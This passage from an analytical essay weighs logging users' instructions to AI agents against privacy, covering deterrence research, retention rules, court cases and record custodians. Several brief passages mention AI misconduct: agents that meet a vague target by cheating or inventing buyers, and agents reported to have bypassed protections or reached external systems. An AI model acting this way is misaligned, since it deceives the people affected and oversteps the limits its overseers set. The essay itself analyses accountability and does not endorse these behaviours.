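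Their second experiment is more informative about design. Every participant was on a video call with an experimenter who could see them but not their roll. Half saw the experimenter's face fill the screen, and the rest saw their own. The average report was 3.99 among those who saw the experimenter and 4.40 among those who saw themselves. Both groups knew that the experimenter could see them, and the experimenter learned the same things about both, but seeing the experimenter's face cut the exaggeration by nearly half. A reminder shown when someone gives an instruction might therefore deter more wrongdoing than a line in the terms of service, although a text reminder would be much weaker than a face.

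Other studies found that being watched had no effect by itself. In *When and why does observability increase honesty?*, Nieper, Beersma and colleagues (2025) ran two online studies with 1,608 people in total, in which participants rolled a die 30 times in private and reported the results. Having another participant see the reports didn't reduce cheating, but letting that observer write a note to the person the participant would deal with next did. In the first study, the average report was 3.93 among people with no observer and 3.81 among people whose observer could pass on a note, a reduction of a bit more than a quarter in the exaggeration. Participants didn't yet know what the next task would be, only that somebody who mattered to them might hear about their reports.

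*On social norms and observability in dishonest behavior* (2023) likewise made participants' decisions visible to others and open to their judgement, but this had no effect on honesty. A nudge towards an honest norm did increase it. People also respond differently to being observed. In *Observability, Honesty, and the Social Image Costs of Lying*, a survey of the German population, Bosch-Rosa, Nosenzo and Neyse (2025) found that men and former citizens of East Germany showed a stronger aversion to lying when others could observe it.

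An explicit order on file works like a visible draw, because whoever opens the record can see the wrongdoing. Observation has reduced cheating most reliably when the draw was visible. A vague goal is more like Bašić and Quercia's setting, or the plain observers in Nieper and colleagues' studies, because a reader can suspect the principal but can't prove anything. The effects in those settings were smaller or absent. A record should also deter more if it could reach someone the principal depends on, such as an employer or an insurer, than if only a stranger at a software company will see it.

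### Reminders on the screen

Vance, Lowry and Eggett studied the same issue in office software. The misconduct was looking up records that an employee had no business reason to see. In *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (2013), they tested four features:

- identifiability, meaning that the system can link what a user does to that user;
- awareness of logging, meaning that users know the system records what they do;
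- awareness of audit, meaning that users know someone reviews the logs;
- electronic presence, meaning that users can tell others are around in the system.

In a factorial survey, people read short scenarios with randomly varied details and rated how likely they would be to do what the character did. All four features lowered their stated intention to break the rules.

*Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts* (2015) tested the four features as changes to a screen. The participants, who saw mock-ups of these changes, worked every day with a system that held sensitive records, at an organisation where more than 300 people used it. The changes made them feel more accountable and again lowered their intention to break the rules.

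The first three features match the first three of the six premises behind keeping instructions, which makes these studies unusually relevant. The studies also separate logging from auditing, which many discussions of surveillance treat as the same thing. The changes were easy to make, and an AI agent could easily show the account holder's name above the text box, with a note that the company keeps instructions and reviews some of them.

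But nobody in either study broke a rule or resisted the temptation to break one. People who read a scenario about snooping can guess which answer looks good, and mentioning an audit makes it easier to guess. The results are decent evidence about which features make people feel accountable, but weak evidence about how much less people would cheat, so I wouldn't use them to estimate a percentage.

### Recording people at work

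Police body cameras are the best-studied case of recording people at work, and the results are less encouraging than those from the laboratory. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) followed 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, where the police department decided at random which officers got cameras first. It found no detectable effect on use of force or civilian complaints. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on force. Complaints tended to fall, but this could be because people were less willing to complain about a filmed encounter.

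One possible reason for the mixed results is that officers often control the camera. Ariel and colleagues (2016) compared ten trials in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras are driven by officer discretion*. Compared with policing without cameras, force was 37 per cent lower where officers followed the rule to film every encounter and 71 per cent higher where they chose when to film. Officers were not randomly assigned to follow the rule, so the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways. Still, it would be unwise to let principals choose which of their instructions are recorded.

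Using force is also very different from ordering fake reviews, because a shop owner at a keyboard has time to weigh the odds that someone will check the recording and an officer in a struggle doesn't.

Call-centre staff who invent donations are a better comparison. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues studied telephone fundraisers whose pay depended on the pledges they claimed to have won. The company checked some pledges by calling people back, and the researchers varied how many false ones it appeared to catch. When the company seemed to catch fewer, a significant fraction of employees claimed more false pledges, but a substantial proportion didn't react. Whether employees reacted was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

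Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mostly because existing employees changed their behavior rather than because the restaurants replaced them. The software searched till records for suspicious patterns and alerted managers, rather than only storing the records for a future investigation, so the chance that someone would look was high.

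Monitoring can also make people behave worse. In *Stripped of Agency* (2023), Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This may be because companies monitor staff who misbehave. But in an experiment with about 200 employees, those who were told they were being monitored cheated more on a task. The effect was weaker when people felt that the employer treated them fairly. The researchers' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. If they are right, a notice that software checks every instruction could lead some principals to rely on the software, rather than themselves, to keep their instructions honest.

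### How often someone would have to look

Someone who cares only about money will cheat if the gain, G, is larger than the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, p. A penalty therefore deters this person only if F is more than G ÷ p.

Suppose that companies record 90 per cent of dishonest orders, that investigators could link 80 per cent of those to a person, that someone looks at 2 per cent of the linked orders, and that half of the ones they look at are recognisable as orders to cheat. The chance of being caught is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.72 per cent, so the penalty has to exceed about 139 times the gain to deter cheating. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show which improvements would help most.

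| Change | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.72% | 139 |
| Companies record every order and link it to a person | 1% | 100 |
| Every order is explicit | 1.44% | 69 |
| Both of the above | 2% | 50 |
| Someone looks at 20% of dishonest orders; the rest as at first | 7.2% | 14 |

If 40 fake reviews earn the shop owner an extra $200, the penalty needed in the first row is nearly $28,000. US law would allow it, since the maximum civil penalty for knowingly breaking the FTC's rule on fake reviews was $53,088 per violation in 2025. But a regulator is unlikely to demand that much from a small shop over $200, and the shop might not be able to pay. A penalty of $2,800, as in the last row, is much more realistic.

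Investigators can examine 20 per cent of dishonest orders while reading far less than a fifth of all instructions. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million orders are dishonest, and that investigators open records only after complaints, half of which are justified. They would need to open 4,000 records, or 0.4 per cent of the total, to reach 2,000 of the 10,000 dishonest orders, so good complaints would help them more than better logs.

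Habitual cheats are also easier to deter than the first row suggests. Suppose an owner orders fake reviews every week for a year, and each week there is a 2 per cent chance that someone opens the owner's file. If whoever opens it sees all the earlier orders, the average order has about a 39 per cent chance of being discovered by the end of the year. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of being punished for any one order is about 14 per cent, and the penalty needed drops to about seven times the gain. This requires the company to keep the instructions for the whole year, and the effect doesn't extend to someone who pads a single insurance claim.

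#### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a 0.72 per cent chance of a huge fine as equal to a 7.2 per cent chance of a fine a tenth the size, but people don't seem to. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, a review of research on crime, Nagin (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. That is another reason to spend money on examining more cases before raising fines.

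Most people, however, aren't the calculating cheat the formula assumes. Crede and von Bieberstein's participants became honest without any threat of a fine, and people in die-roll experiments generally pass up most of what they could gain by lying. If someone's discomfort at being dishonest offsets half the gain, the penalty needed in the first row halves to about 69 times the gain. But delegating to a machine may reduce that discomfort.

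Lopez (2024), in *Honesty & Observability*, registered an experiment on how people respond when they have only a modest chance of being observed, with 900 planned participants. Each draws a numbered envelope from a folder. In some folders all ten envelopes contain the same number, so an experimenter who knows which folder a participant used also knows what they drew. The experimenter can set the chance of observation at 0, 20, 50 or 100 per cent by changing the share of such folders. The registry lists no results yet. Brown, Engelhard and colleagues, in a poster with the same title, describe 124 early observations but don't compare the conditions. They report that most participants at first did not understand that anyone could observe them, and that the team had to rewrite the survey. People who are told about tracing only in a privacy policy would probably miss it too.

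Tax researchers have already compared the effects of two probabilities of being audited, though both were high. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 people, run with the Danish tax authority. Some taxpayers got a letter saying they would certainly be audited, others got a letter saying that half of their group would be, and others got no letter. The letters made people declare more of the income that only they could report, and the letter announcing a certain audit had the larger effect. People evaded almost no tax on income that employers and banks had already reported to the authority. Its computers compare those reports with every tax return, so the chance of being checked is close to 100 per cent.

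No comparable system exists for instructions to AI agents, and building one would mean automatically reading every instruction. With a chance of 0.72 per cent, a record would have to deter people mainly by making them feel that they are on file. That worked in a very short experiment in Paderborn, but the feeling may wear off.

### Moving to where nobody records

Principals who expect to be traced can stop cheating, or they can give their orders through channels that aren't recorded. Finance has tried to record a whole industry's messages, but many have gone unrecorded. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm admitted that its employees, including supervisors who were supposed to enforce the rules, had for years discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal e-mail, none of which the firm kept. The firm paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading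 Commission. By late 2024, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms over similar failures and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

These employees had compliance training and worked under explicit bans, and their employers were legally required to keep the messages, yet a great deal of business moved to unrecorded channels. It isn't clear how much of this was meant to hide anything. WhatsApp is convenient and clients like it, and the fines were for failing to keep the messages, whatever they contained. The cases therefore show that a recording duty can miss a lot, but they don't show that recording drove dishonest people away.

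Regulators could at least punish the firms for missing records, because the firms had a duty to keep them. A shop owner who runs a model on their own computer breaks no such duty. Owners could also look for a marketing company that promises to delete every instruction, and that promise would probably become a selling point if ordinary providers advertised that they keep instructions.

The easiest response is to stay on the same system and hide the dishonesty somewhere harder to check. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied firms in Ecuador after the tax authority told them that their declared revenue didn't match other records. Many firms declared more revenue, but they also declared higher costs, which were harder to verify and offset 96 cents of every extra dollar. Although the enforcement worked almost perfectly on revenue, which the authority could check,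 it raised very little tax.

Tergiman and Villeval (2021), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, saw a similar shift in a laboratory game. The other side could detect some lies afterwards, while others remained deniable. When participants had a reputation to protect, they replaced detectable lies with deniable ones. This is more direct evidence than the central-bank transcripts provide that people who want to deceive will switch to a form they can deny. Someone who gives an agent only a target can likewise deny having wanted it to cheat, whereas an explicit order to cheat would be detectable.

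Displacement is rarely complete, though. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. In 26 per cent of the comparisons there were signs that crime had moved elsewhere, and in 27 per cent there were signs that nearby crime had also fallen. Many offences are opportunistic, and a small obstacle is enough to stop them. Everyday cheating with AI probably includes many offences like this. An employee who adds a false taxi ride to an expense claim because the agent asked whether there was anything else isn't going to install a local model to avoid being traced. But rewording a prompt is much easier than finding another street to burgle, so people could well switch to vague instructions more often than these figures suggest.

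Anyone who tests a recording scheme should therefore count the fake reviews and padded claims rather than the dishonest orders in the log. Suppose that principals give 1,000 explicit orders to cheat before a scheme starts. Afterwards, 200 of them give up, 300 set only a target, which the agent still meets by cheating, 200 move to unrecorded systems and 300 carry on as before. Dishonest orders in the log would fall by 70 per cent, but cheating would fall by only 20 per cent.

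## Privacy and surveillance costs

Most people who use an agent will never ask it for fake reviews, but a rule that requires keeping everyone's instructions would cover theirs too. How much privacy they lose depends on what their instructions contain, which is usually much more than an action log would show.

Suppose the shop owner types, "Ask the supplier to wait until March for the money. My husband's treatment has eaten our savings and I might close the shop, but don't tell them that." The agent sends a polite e-mail, which the action log records as an e-mail to a supplier at 10:14. The instruction record also contains the husband's illness, the couple's finances and a plan that the owner may drop next week. The husband never agreed to this recording and may not know that the agent exists.

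People give agents this sort of background because it gets them better results. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues studied real chatbot conversations and found identifying details in unexpected places, including 48 per cent of translation requests. They also found mentions of sexual preferences and drug use, which software that searches only for names and addresses would miss.

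An archive of instructions also records what people considered but didn't do. An employee who is furious with her manager might have an agent draft a resignation letter, then delete it soon after. A log of sent messages would not include the letter, but in a later dispute over her dismissal, the employer could present the archived draft as proof that she had wanted to leave.

Thieves could steal such an archive, the company holding it could use it for a new purpose, employers could read it, and people could stop making lawful requests because they worry about who will see them. Better security would reduce the risk of theft but would not stop an employer who is entitled to read the archive.

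### Theft and new uses

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch.

Criminals can use stolen private text for blackmail. In 2020, a blackmailer who had stolen notes on roughly 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, demanded money from the company and then from individual patients. Most instructions to agents are much less sensitive than therapy notes, but a large archive would contain some that are just as private.

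The damage from a breach grows with the retention period. A breach can expose about a month of instructions if the company deletes them after 30 days, and five years of them if it keeps them that long. Small deployers may be the most vulnerable, since they also hold instructions and probably have much smaller security teams than the AI providers.

Records can also be put to new uses without being stolen. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report by the UK Information Commissioner's Office, warns that advertising systems may combine what people type with other signals to infer things they never disclosed. Such a system could guess from the message about the supplier that the owner is short of money, and show advertisements for expensive loans.

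A company can also decide to use the data for a new purpose. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking ordinary Claude users to let it train models on their chats, and it extended the retention period from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Users could refuse, so this is a fairly mild case, but a company that kept an archive to catch fraud would always be tempted to repurpose it with less notice.

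### Employers

Employers may already control the records of what their staff type to agents at work. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that administrators decide how long ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu keep users' content. An employer searching these records for padded expense claims could also find out who is pregnant, looking for another job or talking to a union.

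The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar problem in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company had recorded an engineer's messages on a work messaging account, then dismissed him for using the account for private purposes. Some of the messages were to his fiancée and his brother and covered his health and sex life. The court held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, because its courts hadn't properly checked whether the company warned him in advance that it might read the contents of his messages, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

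A workplace archive that satisfied that ruling would need clear notice, a specific reason for opening a file and limits on how much the employer reads. Telling staff to keep private matters out of the work agent would help only a little, because an agent that manages someone's calendar needs access to entries such as hospital appointments.

### Lawful requests people stop making

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of being watched stops people from doing something lawful. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden leaked about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency.

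Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped immediately after the June 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance, by between a fifth and almost a third depending on the comparison. They had been rising before the leaks and kept falling afterward. Groups of less sensitive articles showed no comparable drop.

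*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) used Google data from 11 countries to study how searches for 282 terms changed after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US surveillance. People had rated each term for how likely it was to embarrass the searcher or get them into trouble with the US government. After the leaks, people searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the government, though the fall in the United States was only a few per cent. In other countries, people also searched less for embarrassing terms.

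Neither study is an experiment, and the two effects differ greatly in size. Interest in terrorism also follows the news. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, so reading about terrorism may have been unusually high just before the leaks and may have been going to fall anyway. Some chilling probably occurred, but it would be a mistake to apply the Wikipedia figure to AI agents.

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had an animated character interview people for a health screening. They led some people to believe that a computer was running the character and others that a person was controlling it. Those who thought they were dealing with a computer were less afraid of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly. If users believe that a person may read their instructions, they may well tell agents less. No published study seems to have tested this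 by telling some users of a modern chatbot that their chats are monitored, although that would be easy to do.

The requests that recording discourages most are probably sensitive ones, such as asking an agent to find an addiction clinic or draft a complaint about a manager. A notice that instructions are recorded can't easily deter people from ordering fake reviews without also discouraging some of these requests, because both effects depend on people believing that somebody may read the records.

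Innocent people have little to fear from these records only if few people can open them and false suspicions are cleared up quickly, and both depend on how the system works. Supporters of record-keeping may say that the innocent have nothing to fear, and they have a point, because almost all the records would go unread and an unread record that nobody steals does little direct harm. But Solove (2007), in *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, argues that this reply wrongly treats privacy as a way of hiding wrongdoing. People can also suffer when an organisation uses information about them in ways they can't see or challenge. The employee with the deleted resignation letter did nothing wrong but still has something to fear, and the people who stopped reading about al-Qaeda had nothing to hide either.

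### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI told users that it would permanently remove a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep it. In 2025, it had a legal reason to keep deleted chats that was unrelated to most of those users.

In January 2025, the New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement complained that the company was deleting possible evidence. The magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would do so. On 13 May, the judge ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

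The order covered ChatGPT's free and main paid plans, along with business customers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) without a no-retention agreement. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence. That suspicion was reasonable, because someone who has used a chatbot to get round a newspaper's paywall has a reason to delete the chat, just as Krafton's chief executive deleted his.

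OpenAI published its explanation to users on 5 June, more than three weeks after the order. Anyone who deleted a chat during that time could easily have believed it would be gone within a month.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the two sides. The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it had to continue preserving the output of certain accounts. In October it said that only a small legal and security team could access the stored chats and that it wasn't giving them to anyone at that time.

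The publishers obtained other people's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), they at one point demanded 1.4 billion. The dispute narrowed to a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, but the publishers refused. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued 99.99 per cent of the chats had nothing to do with the case. On that estimate, only about 2,000 were relevant.

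The magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she thought OpenAI hadn't shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of those details and a court order restricting use of the data. A district judge upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, and OpenAI complied. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Microsoft handed over 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant in the same litigation.

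The number of matches found in chat logs depends heavily on what counts as a match. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Abu-Fadel reports in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026) that Microsoft counted 59,545 Copilot logs, or about 0.7 per cent, that shared at least 16 words with the publishers' articles. Both companies have an interest in reporting low numbers.

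Removing names was the main protection that made the disclosure of 20 million chats acceptable to the court. The publishers didn't need names to find out how often ChatGPT copied articles. Instruction records can't rely on the same protection, because an investigator looking for whoever ordered fake reviews needs the person's name.

Keeping a promise to delete can also cause a company legal trouble. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them. MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* quotes a letter in which they describe chats that users had deleted as logs that OpenAI "destroyed".

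### How long providers keep instructions

The table lists the periods given in OpenAI's account of its policies and in Anthropic's and Google's privacy terms for their consumer products, as of late 2025.

| Service | How long the provider keeps a conversation |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days |
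| OpenAI API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; some features store it for longer if the customer wants |
| OpenAI API with zero data retention | Not at all |
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data if the user allows training; up to two years if flagged for breaking the rules |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default, adjustable by the user; up to three years if a human reviewer has seen it |

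AI providers can keep consumer chats for years. But a company that sells a marketing agent would normally use the model through an API, where the provider deletes its copy of the instructions after a month or never stores one. If a business owner ordered the agent to post fake reviews, and a review site traced them to the provider six weeks later, the only copy of the order might be at the company that sells the agent, which can set its own retention rules.

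Providers may soon be able to see even less. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was developing encryption that would make messages unreadable to the company itself. A provider that can't read its customers' instructions can't give them to a regulator. OpenAI said automated checks might pass serious threats to human reviewers, but these would presumably not include lesser wrongdoing such as fake product reviews.

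### Whether EU law would allow it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, limit the data to what is necessary for those purposes (data minimisation) and keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation). Ryan Kriger, a law lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, describes limits on retention as a big part of minimisation.

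Catching fraud can be a legitimate purpose, but it is difficult to show that it requires keeping everyone's instructions. If a company could catch nearly as many offenders by saving an account's instructions only after a complaint, it would be hard to argue that the company needs to keep everyone's.

The EU Court of Justice has been ruling on a similar question about telephone and internet records for more than a decade. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The law covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) the court held that member states couldn't use their own laws to impose the same blanket duty for the purpose of fighting crime.

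*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) set out when EU states may order companies to retain communications data. A state may order general retention for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security. To fight serious crime, it may order companies to keep data about particular groups or places, or to freeze data they already have. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the EU Court of Justice rejected a German law that required general retention for only four weeks for location data and ten weeks for most other data, because even a few weeks of such data could reveal a great deal about someone's private life.

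As with these data, companies would keep instruction records about everyone in case a few people turned out to be guilty, which was the court's main concern. Instruction records are also more revealing. In 2014 the court noted that the law it struck down did not cover the content of messages, but instruction records consist entirely of content. The court has also generally required a serious crime to justify a serious intrusion, and fake reviews and padded taxi fares are not serious crimes.

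The comparison also fails in other ways. The rulings concern laws that force telecoms companies to keep data, and many AI companies would fall outside those laws. The GDPR is the main law that applies to a firm that chooses to keep its own records. An instruction that makes an agent pay someone is also a lot like a payment order, and EU money-laundering rules already make banks keep transaction records for five years, including those of honest customers.

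A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, is the most encouraging for attribution. France's anti-piracy agency wanted to identify the people behind internet addresses that had shared copyrighted files. The court allowed this, even though such wrongdoing is commonplace, provided that companies stored the addresses and identities in a way that stopped anyone from building a detailed picture of a person's life. By analogy, a law requiring companies to keep a link between each agent session and an account holder might survive a legal challenge, but one requiring them to keep everything the account holder typed probably wouldn't.

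#### The Information Commissioner's enquiries

The UK regulator began looking seriously at AI agents on 8 October 2026. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the regulator had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some of the reported cases, agents had bypassed protections or accessed external systems such as Hugging Face. These enquiries concern agents that went wrong, so they have little to do with people who order agents to commit fraud.

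The ICO also opened a call for evidence, which closed on 20 November. The document creates no new duties, but the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) describes what the ICO is asking for. It wants to hear about tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, and about audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data. It also wants real examples of how organisations decide whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one. Because the logging requests are about what agents did, a code that followed them closely would give investigators better action logs but might not require a record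 of the shop owner's order.

### Screening a million instructions

A company could try to spare honest people by having software scan all instructions and keep only the suspicious ones. Suppose that 1,000 instructions in a million order wrongdoing, and that the software catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The company would then keep 900 instructions that order wrongdoing and 9,990 that do not.

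| | Order wrongdoing | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8 per cent, are correct. Most are wrong because there are 999 honest instructions for every dishonest one, even though the filter misjudges few of the instructions it checks. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of correct flags to about 47 per cent. Catching every dishonest instruction at the original false-flag rate would raise it only to about 9 per cent.

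A person who spent two minutes on each of the 10,890 flags would need about nine working weeks to check them all. At the same rates, a service that handles a billion instructions a day would produce almost ten million false flags daily, so nobody could check more than a small sample.

The effect on individuals is worse than the 1 per cent error rate suggests. If errors were independent, an honest person who gave 100 instructions would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Real errors would cluster, so most people would get fewer false flags, but some would get them constantly. These would include crime novelists and fraud investigators, who have good reasons to type things like "write a fake review that looks real".

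A flag could still justify a mild response, such as making the agent ask a question before it acts, but it would be a poor reason to accuse anyone or to open the rest of someone's file. Complaints are probably a better trigger for opening files. If half of them are justified, as in the earlier example, half of the files investigators open belong to someone who ordered wrongdoing, compared with 8 per cent for the filter.

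The filter would also miss many owners who only typed "get our rating to 4.8 by Friday".

### Keeping less

A company could record only consequential acts, such as payments, public posts, and tax or insurance filings. The software would hold each conversation for, say, a day. If the agent posted a review, the software would save the instructions behind that post, including any standing instructions, and delete everything else. It would delete an unsent resignation letter, for example, and also a message about a supplier, provided that private e-mails didn't count as consequential.

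This would keep most explicit orders to cheat but lose much of the evidence about vague ones. If the shop owner asked on Monday whether review sites can detect invented customers and on Thursday told the agent to reach 4.8 by any means, the record would contain only Thursday's message. An accused employee would also find it harder to prove that no other instruction existed.

Short retention reduces all four costs to some extent and is simple to run. But it works badly for wrongdoing that is discovered slowly, and it makes habitual cheats harder to catch. In the earlier example of an owner who orders fake reviews every week for a year, keeping orders for only four weeks cuts the average order's chance of being discovered from about 39 per cent to about 8 per cent.

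Freezing records on request can recover some of that. When a review site complains, the company stops deleting the suspect's instructions until someone has investigated, while everyone else's are still deleted on the normal schedule. This is close to what the EU court allows for telephone data. But a freeze can't restore instructions deleted before the complaint arrived.

The third option is to keep a hash, a short code computed from a text, and delete the text. This protects privacy well but removes most of the ability to identify who ordered wrongdoing. The shop owner who ordered fake reviews has the only copy of the order and will not produce it. An honest employee who saved their own messages could use the hashes to prove that those messages are genuine.

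Someone with the stored hash of a short instruction could also discover its text by hashing a few thousand likely orders, such as "post 40 five-star reviews", and checking for a match. Adding a long random number to each instruction before hashing prevents this, but the principal has to keep the number as well as the text.

A company could combine these methods by keeping for three months the text of instructions that led to consequential acts, freezing it if someone complains, and keeping only hashes after that. This would lose fairly little evidence about fake reviews, which a site may notice within weeks. But if an inspector opens a false tax return three years later, the text would be gone, and the hash would help only if the taxpayer had kept a copy of the instructions and wanted to show it.

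## Who should hold the records and who may open them

However short the retention period, somebody has to hold the records in the meantime, and that custodian could rewrite, leak or destroy them. Five questions help to compare the candidates:

1. Does the custodian see the whole instruction?
2. Would it gain from hiding or altering the record?
3. Can it keep the record confidential?
4. Can a victim reach the record?
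5. Will the record still exist when someone needs it?

| Custodian | Sees it all? | Gains from tampering? | Keeps it confidential? | Victim can reach it? | Still there later? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Only what reached the model | Rarely, unless its own model or staff are at fault | Good security, but a huge target | Through the police, a court or a platform | Often gone after 30 days |
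| Deployer | Usually, including the standing instructions | Often | Varies, and an employer may read its staff's messages | Through a regulator or a lawsuit | Until the firm deletes it or closes |
| Principal | Their own words, seldom the standing instructions | Yes, if guilty | Yes | Only if the principal cooperates or a court insists | Until the principal deletes it |
| Other party to the transaction | No, only the resulting act | Sometimes, in a dispute | Has little to leak | Often is the victim | As long as its other business records |
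| Independent body | Only what others send it | Little, unless the firms it checks also pay it | One archive holds everything | Yes, if its rules allow | As long as its funding lasts |
| State | Only what the law makes others send | Yes, when officials are suspects | Could use it against critics | Through the police or a regulator | Yes |

### The provider and the deployer

A provider has little reason to protect a customer who explicitly ordered fake reviews. But if the customer only gave the model a target to meet and the model invented the buyers, the record is evidence against the provider's own product.

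The search protocol of Chocron and colleagues relies on logs held by the provider. The provider answers only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limits how many it accepts, and records them for audit. It also hides each request from the customer, which makes sense during an investigation, but the customer should learn of the search before anyone punishes them. The protocol assumes that the provider is honest and does not cover one that colludes with the customer.

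The deployer usually has a more complete record, but also more to hide. In the log designed by Nguyen and Husain, the organisation signs every entry with its own key. They acknowledge that anyone with that key could write a different history that passes every check. Suppose a log of instructions worked the same way, and the software company's system prompt had told the agent to "use any method that raises the customer's ratings". After hearing from a regulator, the company could change this to "use honest methods", recalculate the hashes and sign everything again.

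The company could also insert an order that the shop owner never gave, because the company signs each entry itself. If owners signed their own messages with keys that only they held, the company couldn't forge an order, though it could still delete one. Nguyen and Husain suggest using outside witnesses, keeping copies of the log's hashes elsewhere, or protecting the key with hardware. Sending hashes to an outsider is probably the cheapest of these, and a deployer that refuses to do even that is asking others to trust its records without a way to check them.

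### The principal

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of everything an AI agent does on their own hardware. Zhang's program, PunkGo, keeps such a record. An agent has to submit its actions to the program, which handles each one as follows:

1. It checks that the agent has permission for the action and enough left in its budget, which limits how much an agent can do.
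2. If the owner has marked that kind of action as needing approval, it pauses the action and logs the request. It later logs the owner's answer too.
3. It adds the action to a log that the agent can't edit.
4. It returns a receipt containing the entry's hash.

The log uses a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The program hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the owner needs only the entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. A log of 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so the proof takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. The owner could therefore show an insurer one approval and keep the other 9,999 entries private. This proves only that the approval exists, and to show that the log contains no order to cheat, the owner would have to open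 all of it.

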